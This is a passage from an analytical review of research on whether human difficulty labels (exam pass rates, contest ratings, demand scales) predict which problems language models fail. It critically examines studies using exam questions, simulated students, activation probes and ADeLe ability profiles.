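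The 0.13 for the USMLE is less informative than it looks. On about three quarters of the questions, at most two of the 21 models failed, so there was little variation for student difficulty to predict. Some of the scores also look odd. GPT-4.1 scored 89.5%, below the 96.6% of its smaller version, and o4-mini scored 78.0%, about the same as Llama 2 13B. Perhaps the grading program couldn't read some of the answers. Newer models presumably leave even fewer failures to study.

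The mismatch is also mostly in one direction, since a low student pass rate was a poor sign that models would fail, but a high one was a good sign that most would succeed. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, the share that most models failed was zero for the USMLE and SAT reading, 0.4% for Cambridge and 1.3% for SAT mathematics. Questions that are easy for children and hard for models, like the one about the rolling ball, seem to be very rare in these exams.

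### How well models judge what students find hard

To get difficulty ratings, Li, Chen and colleagues showed each model the question with its correct answer. GPT-4.1's ratings correlated best with student difficulty, averaging 0.44 over the four exams. GPT-5's averaged 0.34, so a more capable model didn't necessarily rate difficulty more accurately. The ratings of the stronger models agreed more with each other than with student difficulty.

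This agreement limits what one can gain by averaging several models. Suppose each model's ratings have a correlation of r with student difficulty and s with every other model's ratings. The average of k models then has a correlation of

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × s)

If each model's correlation with student difficulty (r) is 0.4 and the models' correlation with each other (s) is 0.6, the correlation between their average and student difficulty can't exceed about 0.52, however many models one adds. If the models had only the true difficulty in common, s would be 0.16 and a large enough group would recover the student ranking perfectly. In practice, averaging the best 14 models raised the correlation for SAT mathematics from 0.56 to 0.66, and adding weaker models lowered it. Averaging didn't help on the USMLE.

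Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that how hard questions are for the models matches how hard they are for students even less well than the models' difficulty ratings do. This is true when compared with the best models' ratings, but for the average model, the two sets of correlations in the table are practically the same.

Capable models also tend to underestimate difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reading and writing questions. GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions hard, and GPT-5.4 labelled fewer than 5% of them hard. GPT-5 still put the questions in roughly the right order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.46, because it labelled all of the easy questions easy but only 89% of the medium ones and 57% of the hard ones. The study shares several authors, and probably most of its questions, with the one by Li,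 Chen and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Better independent evidence comes from Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the ENEM. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from one to ten. All ten underestimated it, OpenAI's o3 by about three points. The highest rank correlation any model achieved with its best prompt was 0.37. Adding a constant to the ratings would correct the underestimation but would not improve the poor ranking.

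Li, Chen and colleagues also compared each model's difficulty ratings with its own mistakes. On average, a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right only 56% of the time. They call this a lack of introspection, but the test doesn't really measure that, because the models already had the correct answers when they rated the questions, and the prompt asked how hard each question was, not whether the model would have solved it. A model that judged student difficulty perfectly could also score near 50% if its own mistakes were unrelated to what students find hard.

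### Prompting models to act as weak students

Test designers could save a lot of money if models could stand in for students. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this idea with prompts such as "You are a weak student with low-level medical proficiency." With this prompt, GPT-5's score on the USMLE fell from 94.6% to 93.9%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 96.1% to 96.6%. Most changes on the four exams were similarly small, and the models still solved questions that a weak student would miss.

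The prompt may partly explain the poor result, since it didn't describe what weak students get wrong and told the model to work step by step. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) did better with a more elaborate method in *Take Out Your Calculators*. For each of 631 NAEP mathematics questions, they had a model simulate a class of 300 students at four skill levels, using NAEP's descriptions of each level. The share of simulated students who answered correctly correlated with the real pass rate at up to 0.78. A combination of three Gemma models, chosen because they did well, reached between 0.75 and 0.82, depending on the grade. When the researchers asked models directly what percentage of students would succeed, the correlations were between −0.14 and 0.14.

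Acquaye and colleagues suggest that models with weaker mathematics make better simulated students, but their results don't fit this very well. Gemma 3 27B solved 83% of the questions itself and had correlations above 0.70 in every grade. Llama 3.1 8B solved 81%, but its correlations were only 0.42 to 0.44.

It's also unclear how much the role-play contributes to the correlation. A simulated class is 300 attempts by one model, and a model that can solve about three quarters of the questions will fail some of them much more often than others. If students fail the same ones, the correlation would be high even if the model didn't imitate students at all. Running 300 attempts per question without the role-play would test this. If the correlation stayed high, it would be some of the best evidence that students and models find the same questions hard, at least in school mathematics and for models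 of this strength.

### When human raters disagree

For written answers, researchers sometimes use disagreement between human raters as a measure of difficulty. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored schoolchildren's short answers to the same ten questions. The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

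Hardy tested whether models matched the human scores better on questions where human raters agreed more with each other. The estimated coefficient was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28. The 890 results cover only ten questions, so there are only ten values of human agreement. With ten data points, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to differ significantly from zero, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

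One of the ten questions asked pupils to name a trait of Rose, a character in a story, and support it with a detail. Human raters agreed almost perfectly (0.97), but the best model reached 0.73 and GPT-4 only 0.50. In small replications, Hardy found that models often accepted answers such as "frustrated" or "helping", which describe Rose's mood or actions in one scene rather than her traits.

Disagreement between raters measures how hard an answer is to score, which has little to do with how hard the question is to answer. If nine in ten pupils leave a question blank, the question is very hard but easy to score. If a question asks for a reaction to a poem, nearly every pupil may earn some credit while the raters disagree over a point or two. Raters often disagree because the scoring rules are vague. Hardy's result therefore doesn't show whether models fail the same exam questions as students.

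### Why students and models might differ

The explanation with the most direct evidence involves distractors, which are wrong options that test writers often base on common student errors. One NAEP question asks for the most commonly used measure of inflation. Many students chose gross domestic product instead of the consumer price index, but even the smallest model that Säuberli and colleagues tested gave that wrong answer almost no probability. They also built a baseline that treats all wrong options as equally tempting. Only a few very large models predicted students' answers significantly better than this baseline, and only on the easiest Cambridge level.

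The simulated students in Acquaye and colleagues' study did little better. Their most popular wrong answer matched that of real students on 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Chance is 33% for four-option questions, not the 25% that Acquaye and colleagues give, because only three of the options are wrong. Models often choose different wrong answers from students, but neither study measured how much the wrong options contribute to a question's difficulty.

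Models probably found the postgraduate question about sputtering easy because they can recall rare facts, but only indirect evidence supports this explanation for exam results. It would fit the weak correlation on the USMLE and the finding by Säuberli and colleagues that models were more like students in reading than in history or economics. However, the USMLE results varied little to begin with, and the history and economics questions more often had pictures, which the models received as text descriptions. A proper test would check how often each fact appears in the training data.

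The evidence on figures and layout concerns how models judge difficulty. Brant and colleagues replaced the figures in 393 ENEM questions with text descriptions and deliberately left some errors in. The models' difficulty ratings were less accurate for these questions. In mathematics, students found questions with figures easier than those without, while the models rated the two groups about equally difficult. No model saw an actual figure, so these results don't show whether figures make exams harder for models that can process images.

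Spelling could matter because a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks misspelled words into unusual pieces. Hardy found some evidence that scoring works best when the tokenizer has a medium-sized vocabulary, which would fit this explanation. However, models from the same family tend to share a tokenizer, so the cause could be something else about those families. Exam questions rarely contain misspellings, so misspellings are more likely to affect models that score children's writing than models that take the exam.

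## Competition mathematics and what models encode about difficulty

Mathematics contests also provide problems with results from real students, and models from 2024 and 2025 failed enough of these problems for a comparison with students to be informative. Researchers have used contest problems to look for information about difficulty in the numbers a model computes while it processes a problem. Those numbers could contain a good estimate of how hard a problem is for people even if the model fails quite different problems from the ones people fail.

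### A difficulty scale for contest problems

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes E2H-AMC, a set of 3,975 contest problems. The easiest come from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), whose youngest entrants are in middle school. Students who do well there can go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The hardest come from the February round of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and approach olympiad level. Ding and colleagues removed the answer options from the AMC problems, so models have to produce answers that students could pick from a list.

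The difficulty label starts from the share of contestants who solved each problem. Ding and colleagues fitted a Rasch model with an added floor for lucky guesses. This works well within one contest, but AIME entrants are much stronger than AMC entrants, so the shares aren't comparable across contests. They used Art of Problem Solving's ratings for each contest as a reference to get a single scale from 0 to 1.

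The label therefore depends heavily on which contest a problem comes from. The dataset's page, *Easy2Hard Bench*, gives a difficulty of 0.50 to a 2016 AIME problem that 84% of contestants solved, but only 0.29 to a 2018 AMC problem that 5% solved. Some adjustment for the contest is necessary, but here it may be too large. The page also lists reference difficulty ranges, apparently from Art of Problem Solving, which are higher for the AMC problem (3.5 to 4.5) than for the AIME problem (3 to 3.5).

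Fifteen sample problems on the page list both a difficulty label and the share of contestants who solved them. The AMC problems all have lower labels than the AIME and November HMMT problems, which all have lower labels than the February HMMT problems. Ranking the problems by these three groups gives a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the label, compared with 0.47 for the share of contestants who failed. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that anyone who can recognize the contest can largely predict the label.

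Over such a wide range, the difficulty label does predict average model performance. Ding and colleagues tested six leading models of early 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and found that the models' accuracy fell as the label rose. This fits the earlier result for MATH, where ratings were more useful across all five levels than within the hardest one.

### How a linear probe works

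A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an activation, which each layer updates. In a large model, the list has thousands of entries. A linear probe is a regression fitted to predict a quantity, such as a difficulty label, from one of these lists.

To train a probe, a researcher runs each problem through the model and saves the activation at one layer, for one of the last tokens of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The regression then finds a weight for each entry, so that the weighted sum comes close to the label:

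predicted difficulty = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the entries of the activation, w₁ to w_d are the weights and b is a constant, which some researchers leave out. There are often more weights than training problems, so an ordinary regression could fit the training labels perfectly and still be useless on new problems. Ridge regression reduces this risk by adding a penalty for large weights. It minimizes

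Σ (label − predicted difficulty)² + α × Σ w²

where the first sum runs over the training problems and the second over the weights, and a larger α means a stronger penalty. The researcher repeats this for many layers and token positions, keeps the combination that does best on held-out problems, and reports the correlation between predicted and actual labels. The language model itself stays the same throughout.

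A high correlation means that a weighted sum of the activation values can estimate the label. The model may or may not use that information when it solves the problem. A probe could presumably also detect whether a problem is about geometry, but that would not show that the model fails geometry problems.

### Sixty models and two sets of problems

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 open models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used 500 problems from E2H-AMC, training on 400 at a time and testing on the other 100. The best probe had a correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty, and the worst model's probe reached 0.82. They did the same with GSM8K, using difficulty labels that Ding and colleagues had estimated from language models' results, and the best correlation was 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell concluded that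 models encode human difficulty well but represent difficulty for other language models poorly.

The two correlations come from different problem sets, so they differ in more than the source of the label. E2H-AMC runs from middle-school contests to near-olympiad problems, while GSM8K contains only elementary arithmetic. If GSM8K had 38% of E2H-AMC's spread in difficulty, the narrower range alone would lower a correlation of 0.88 to 0.58.

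The GSM8K labels also depend partly on human judgment, because Ding and colleagues chose the leaderboard models to match it. The labels agreed with a majority of human judges on 94% of the pairs they checked. If models encode human difficulty strongly, they can probably also represent a label this close to human judgment, so the narrow range of GSM8K seems a better explanation for the gap.

Lugoloobi and Russell then tested whether steering a model along the probe's direction changes how it solves problems. While Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B worked on the MATH-500 problems, they steered its activations using a multiple of the probe's weights, from −3 (toward "easy") to +3 (toward "hard"). Steering toward "easy" raised accuracy on problems of every predicted difficulty, shortened the answers and made the model write more Python code. Steering toward "hard" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems.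 On one problem, the unsteered model repeated the fragment "legitim" until it reached its length limit, but with steering at −3 it wrote some code and gave the correct answer, 64.

These gains may have little to do with difficulty. A small model that often gets stuck in repetition could improve after any change that gets it unstuck, so the gains need to be compared with the effects of random changes of the same size. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They adjusted attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that responded differently to easy and hard problems. In two of the models, adjusting these heads toward "easy" lowered a separate probe's predicted difficulty more than adjusting random heads did. In Qwen2.5-7B,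 adjusting random heads lowered it more, by 0.370 compared with 0.135.

Lugoloobi and Russell also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 MATH problems, and fitted new probes after each step. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The AMC probes stayed as good or improved, while the GSM8K probes lost up to half their correlation in the early and middle layers. With the overall trend removed, training steps with better AMC probes had higher accuracy, and steps with better GSM8K probes had lower accuracy. Lugoloobi and Russell take this as evidence that human labels are the more stable measure of difficulty during training, which would matter for curriculum design.

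This is fairly weak evidence because it comes from one training run of one small model. The model changes little from one step to the next, so the 67 steps provide far fewer than 67 independent observations, and the reported significance (p < 0.001 for AMC) is probably overstated. MATH also includes some AMC problems, so training on it could have preserved information useful for AMC but not for GSM8K.

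### Human difficulty and success on the same problems

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, fixed the main flaw by using E2H-AMC for both human and model difficulty. They ran every problem 50 times on each of two Qwen models and five times on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings. They then trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the human label and the other to predict the model's own success rate. They trained and tuned the probes on 800 problems and tested them on the other 2,975.

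For comparison, they predicted both quantities from the words of the problem alone. This baseline, TF-IDF, counts each word and gives more weight to words that appear in few problems.

| Spearman correlation on E2H-AMC | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, from activations | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
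| Human difficulty, from word counts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Own success rate, from activations | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success rate, from word counts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The gap between human difficulty and model difficulty remains when both are measured on the same problems, and it widens as GPT-OSS-20B reasons more. The correlation with human difficulty hardly changes, but the correlation with the model's own success rate falls from 0.58 to 0.40.

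The probes for the model's own success nevertheless predicted its failures better than the human labels did at the low, medium and high settings. Lugoloobi and colleagues took the most common of five answers as the model's final answer and tested how well each measure separated solved from unsolved problems. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem gets a higher predicted success than a randomly chosen unsolved one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The success probes reached 0.79, 0.74 and 0.69 at the three settings, respectively.

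As reasoning increased, the correlation between the success probes' predictions and the human labels also fell, from about 0.65 to about 0.45. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that human and model difficulty diverge as models become more capable. That may well be true, but this comparison uses predicted rather than actual success, and the predictions were becoming less accurate, which would tend to lower the correlation anyway.

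### Why success gets harder to predict

Some of the fall in the correlation from 0.58 to 0.40 comes from how success was measured. Five attempts per problem can produce only six success rates, and many problems are tied at five out of five. If the true success rates at the high setting averaged 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, five attempts would measure them with a reliability of about 0.87, which would lower a correlation by about 7%. If 64% of problems were tied at five out of five, the highest possible Spearman correlation would be about 0.86. These effects are too small to explain the whole fall.

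A shortage of failures to learn from may explain more of the drop in the probes' AUROC on AMC problems. GPT-OSS-20B solved 60% of these problems at the low setting and 84% at the high setting, so the 640 problems used to fit each probe would have included roughly 250 failures at the low setting and 100 at the high one. On MATH, the model solved 92% at the high setting, but Lugoloobi and colleagues had 6,000 problems for fitting the probes, which would still include nearly 500 failures. The AUROC on MATH didn't fall (0.85 at low and 0.86 at high).

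Lugoloobi and colleagues emphasize an average AUROC over three benchmarks, which makes the result for MATH easy to miss. With more reasoning, that average fell from 0.78 to 0.64, mostly because of the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS-20B solved 28 of them at the high setting, so the probe's AUROC of 0.375 depends on where it ranked two failures. Without the AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. More reasoning may make a model's failures harder to predict from its activations, but the evidence is much weaker than the three-benchmark average suggests.

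Current models solve nearly all of these contest problems. A model that solves 98% of E2H-AMC would fail about 13 of the 640 training problems. That is too few to train a useful probe, so anyone repeating the study would need harder problems.

### Whether models "know" what people find hard

Lugoloobi and Russell describe models as having a strong implicit representation of human difficulty that they struggle to put into words. This would fit the earlier finding that models rate the difficulty of exam questions rather poorly when asked. But word counts alone reach 0.72 to 0.74 on the human label without any understanding of mathematics. The words in a problem can suggest which competition it came from. A problem about cupcakes is probably from an early AMC round, and one about hyperplanes in five dimensions is probably from the HMMT.

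The contest largely determines the difficulty label, so a probe could do very well by picking up each contest's style, even its formatting. Ding and colleagues took the AMC and AIME problems from web pages but used text-recognition software to extract the HMMT problems from PDF files, and the two processes may leave different traces in the text. Measuring the correlation separately within each contest would show how much of the 0.88 remains.

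Word counts also predict human difficulty much better than they predict a model's success. In all five columns of the table, the gap between the two correlations is larger for word counts than for activations. For GPT-OSS-20B at the high setting, for example, it is 0.49 for word counts and 0.43 for activations. The human label is easier to predict from the text, so its higher correlation with activations doesn't show that models are especially sensitive to what people find hard.

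Model size also makes little difference. Lugoloobi and Russell's probes had the same correlation with human difficulty, 0.84, on Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though the smaller model can presumably solve few of these problems. A probe evidently doesn't need activations from a model that can solve the problems.

Activations contain some information that word counts miss, since they add about 0.1 to 0.15 to the correlation. Lee and colleagues tested how much of a probe's success comes from simpler properties of a problem. Their probes had correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 with DeepMath's difficulty ratings, which a language model may have helped produce. After they controlled for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its first token, the correlations fell to between 0.10 and 0.43, depending on the model.

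Lee and colleagues applied the same probes to MATH-500 without retraining and found correlations of 0.25 to 0.47 with its difficulty levels. The correlations were about as high within each subject, such as algebra or geometry, so subject alone doesn't explain them. Models probably encode some general information about difficulty, but much less than a correlation of 0.88 suggests.

### Predicting a model's errors

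A probe can recover a label accurately even if the label predicts errors poorly. On E2H-AMC, probes recover human difficulty from GPT-OSS-20B's activations more accurately than they predict the model's own success, but the predictions of success are better at identifying which problems the model will fail. Even a perfect estimate of the human label would predict failures no better than the label itself, which at the high reasoning setting separated solved from unsolved problems with an AUROC below 0.69.

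Labels that come from models aren't always hard to recover. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) trained probes on four models to predict how many tokens a Qwen model would write on 497 contest problems. The correlations were 0.77 to 0.79, but reasoning length tends to rise with human difficulty ratings, so it isn't fully independent of them.

Other researchers have predicted success directly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions and found that the probes also predicted correct answers on other knowledge tests, more accurately than the models' own stated confidence did. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that this method did worse on mathematics, with an AUROC of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 on GSM8K. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues could predict, before a model wrote its first token, whether its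 step-by-step reasoning would succeed, and did so better than a classifier given only the text.

One practical use for such predictions is routing, which means sending each query to the cheapest model that is likely to answer it correctly. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each available model and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − λ × cost

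where cost runs from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much the user cares about it. With λ at 0.1, a cheap model with a 90% chance and a cost of 0.1 scores 0.89, and an expensive one with a 95% chance and a cost of 1 scores 0.85, so the query goes to the cheap model. If the cheap model's chance were only 60%, the query would go to the expensive one. A human label is less suited to this because it gives the same ranking for every model, and a new query from a user doesn't come with a pass rate.

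On the MATH test, routing among five options got 92.1% right for $12.56, while GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting got 92.0% for $40.00. Routing therefore saved about 70%, but the medium setting alone got 91.4% for $11.78, so a user could have had most of the benefit without any probes. A router that knew in advance which models would succeed would have scored 95.7% for $6.44, so better predictions of failure could still help a lot. On GSM8K, routing did no better than using Qwen2.5-Math-7B for everything.

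## Rating what each task demands

Most of the labels so far, from expert ratings to pass rates, reduce a problem's difficulty to one number. They may predict models' failures poorly because people are bad judges of difficulty, or because one number leaves out too much. A legal question and a geometry problem can be equally hard for people but for different reasons, and a model may be good at only one of them.

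### What people expect to be hard

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared people's expectations with the results of 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, of which the most capable was GPT-4. They used five kinds of task:

| Task | What the model has to do | Measure of human difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
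| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another city | How little known the city is |
| Science | Answer basic or graduate-level multiple-choice questions | Existing human difficulty ratings |
| Transforms | Edit or reformat information, such as a conference schedule | Length of the text and amount of editing |

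Zhou and colleagues asked people, mostly non-experts, how hard they expected the tasks to be, and chose the difficulty measures that best matched the answers. They then fitted a logistic curve to convert each measure into the percentage of people expected to fail. On this scale, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and unscrambling one sixteen-letter word scores 97.

Accuracy fell as expected difficulty rose, and the correlations were high for everything except BLOOM on addition. These labels predicted accuracy much better than most of the labels Kordi and colleagues tested, probably because each one covers a single kind of task over a very wide range of difficulty. Extra carries, like extra steps in GSM8K, give both people and models more chances to make a mistake.

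Zhou and colleagues found that models made errors at almost every level of difficulty, including the easiest. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% right even on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. If models made no errors on easy questions, people could skip checking those answers. In a second study, participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, so checking didn't make up for the errors.

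Some of the "easy" items weren't very easy, though. Of three sample locality questions, the one with the lowest difficulty asks for the largest city within 27 km of Toronto, and participants expected 92% of people to fail it. A model's failure on this question therefore doesn't show that models fail at things people find easy. Short anagrams are better evidence because people do expect to solve them, and GPT models still got some wrong.

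Tests of newer models have found similar failures. In an online follow-up, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples from models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these examples don't show how common the failures are. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) gives rates for word puzzles. More than 80% of people found words such as "data", "papa" and "loll", while the models missed them more than 92% of the time. These words are presumably in the models' vocabulary, so the difficulty must lie in finding words by their spelling.

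The best evidence on current models comes from Kelly and colleagues. On 60 of the 86 original items that all four human testers solved, at least one of the 18 models failed at least once in six attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, had a 98.3% chance of getting all of sixteen attempts right on mathematical and symbolic items, and a 90.2% chance on visual ones. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the figures were 97.5% and 69.9%. The items were selected because models had failed them, but these rates suggest that a model can be nearly error-free on one kind of easy task and unreliable on another, a difference that a single difficulty rating can't represent.

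### Eighteen scales instead of one

Several of the same researchers developed a method for rating different sources of difficulty separately. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It covers 16,108 text questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, with each question rated on 18 scales. A demand is something a solver needs to answer correctly, and a higher level means the solver needs more of it.

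Eleven of the scales describe abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding what other people believe. Five describe knowledge, from everyday facts to applied sciences such as medicine. The last two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs. A separate rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, so it is 75% for a question with four options.

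Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three example questions for every level. The levels also have an intended meaning in terms of people. At level L, a group of 10^L people should have more than a 95% chance of including at least one who succeeds. If p is the share of people who can do it, this means

1 − (1 − p)^(10^L) > 0.95

This requires p to be above about 26% at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0.3% at level 3.

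These percentages are hard to take literally. One question, rated level 2 for mathematical knowledge, is to find the new length of a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long after it is enlarged to a width of 10 cm. If answering it takes more than level 1, at most 26% of people could do it, which seems far too few. Raters assign the levels by comparing each question with the descriptions, so the levels are still opinions about difficulty, but more detailed ones.

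The supplement to the version published in *Nature*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), gives full ratings for a few questions. Here are the main ones for a question about a Baron Todd and a medical question about a 58-year-old man:

| Demand | Baron Todd | 58-year-old man |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (human time) | 2 | 2 |
| Atypicality | 3 | 3 |
| Finding details in a text | 3 | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | 2 | 3 |
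| Logical reasoning | 2 | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0 | 2 |
| Everyday knowledge | 3 | 0 |
| Natural science | 0 | 4 |
| Applied science, including medicine | 0 | 5 |

Difficulty labels based on human completion time would be the same for these questions. But suppose a model has an ability of 4 on every scale except applied science, where it has 3, and its chance of meeting each demand follows the Rasch formula. On the Baron Todd question, the demand it is most likely to fail is one level below its ability, and it has a 73% chance of meeting it. On the medical question, the applied science demand is two levels above its ability, and it has a 12% chance of meeting it.

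People and GPT-4o both rated the highest demand of two other questions in the supplement at level 5. One asks which osteopathic technique suits a patient with bone cancer and back pain, and that demand is for applied science. The other asks whether a polynomial with certain properties exists, and the demand is for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o answered only the first correctly. This fits the idea that the kind of demand matters as well as the level, though the medical question had ten answer options and the polynomial question had none.

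### How a model gets an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale by plotting its success rate at each level of that demand. At level 3 of natural science, for example, they use only questions whose other demands are all at 3 or below, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause. They then fit a falling logistic curve to the points. The ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 questions. They repeat this for all 18 scales to get the model's profile.

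A model's average score depends on the mix of questions, but its ability on this scale should not. Llama got 62% of the natural-science selection right. If a test designer repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, Llama's score would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3. Unlike an ability estimated with item response theory (IRT), this estimate also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

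The method doesn't remove every effect of the mix of questions. A model will look worse at natural science if the level 4 science questions also require level 4 logic, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curves depend on such correlations. They also add an imaginary point at level 20, where the model always fails, and give it half the total weight in the fit. This point strongly influences abilities above 5, because the benchmarks contain very few questions that hard.

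The profiles of the fifteen models tested look plausible. Larger models did better on the knowledge scales, while models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, did better on logic and mathematics. The reasoning models also did better at understanding people's beliefs, but only about 300 questions test this.

### Predicting success on new benchmarks

A profile explains past results, but a useful difficulty label should also predict new ones. Zhou and colleagues tried a simple formula that calculates the chance of meeting each demand, as in the Baron Todd example, and averages them. The result depends heavily on the kind of average. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The chances are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their geometric mean is 52%, but if the model must meet every demand and the chances are independent, it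 will succeed only 7% of the time. In the tests, the geometric mean separated successes from failures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.738, but its probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average.

The main predictor is a random forest, which combines many decision trees and learns from a model's past results how the ratings relate to success. Zhou and colleagues trained one for each of the fifteen models. They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings (lists of numbers representing a question's words) and with a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned to predict success from the text. The supplement adds two simpler baselines, a single difficulty rating from 1 to 5 and a Bloom level, both assigned by GPT-4o.

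| AUROC, averaged over fifteen models | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 demands and unguessability | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Single difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Bloom level | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |

The averages give more weight to stronger models. For the last two columns, the researchers left whole tasks or benchmarks out of the training data. The demand ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar benchmarks, but they did better on new ones. Their probabilities were also more accurate on new benchmarks, off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. The word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, so they had probably learned to recognize the familiar ones.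 The comparison doesn't include probes that predict success from a model's own activations.

Comparing the detailed ratings with a single rating gives the most direct evidence on whether the problem is reducing difficulty to one number. The detailed ratings are ahead by 0.11 on familiar benchmarks but only 0.05 on new ones. Nearly all of that remaining advantage comes from the nine older-style models, which don't reason at length. Their unweighted average on new benchmarks is 0.77 with the detailed ratings and 0.68 with the single rating. For the six reasoning models, the averages are 0.70 and 0.69. The single rating was slightly better for the two largest models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

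The weaker predictions are a serious limitation, because today's leading models all reason at length. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to the benchmarks, which have too few very hard questions and leave out some combinations of demands. Both explanations are reasonable, but only a test on harder and more varied questions could confirm them.

### Are these human labels?

GPT-4o assigned all 289,944 demand ratings, so they are human labels only in the sense that people wrote the descriptions. To check them, five people rated 50 questions on each scale and settled their differences through the Delphi method, in which raters revise their judgments after seeing the group's. The researchers measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

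r_WG = 1 − (variance between raters / variance expected from random ratings)

The average was 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o. On a six-level scale, 0.86 corresponds to a typical gap of about one level. Some gaps were much larger. People rated a question about the results of fertilization 0 for applied science, while GPT-4o rated it 4.

The ratings don't seem to depend much on the choice of rater. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, the AUROC on new benchmarks fell from 0.747 to 0.739. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it fell to 0.714. Shuffling the answer options of 200 questions also changed GPT-4o's ratings very little.

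A model might also misjudge the same questions that it fails. The researchers tested this by measuring the correlation between GPT-4o's failures and its disagreements with human raters on each of the 18 scales. The average correlation was −0.06, which they take as evidence that the two are mostly unrelated. But the correlations range from −0.35 to 0.38, and the positive and negative ones cancel out in the average. With 50 questions per scale, chance would put about one of the 18 correlations beyond ±0.28, but five are. GPT-4o's rating errors may therefore be related to its failures on some scales, positively on some and negatively on others.

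A larger limitation is that GPT-4o also assigned the single difficulty ratings, so the comparison shows only that several numbers are better than one when a language model does the rating. It doesn't show whether people's ratings would improve in the same way, because people rated too few questions to train a predictor. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gives another reason to distrust a model's single rating. It asked models to rate graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them, and the ratings poorly predicted whether the models would succeed. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on the problems that the models had rated as easy.

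### Choosing the scales

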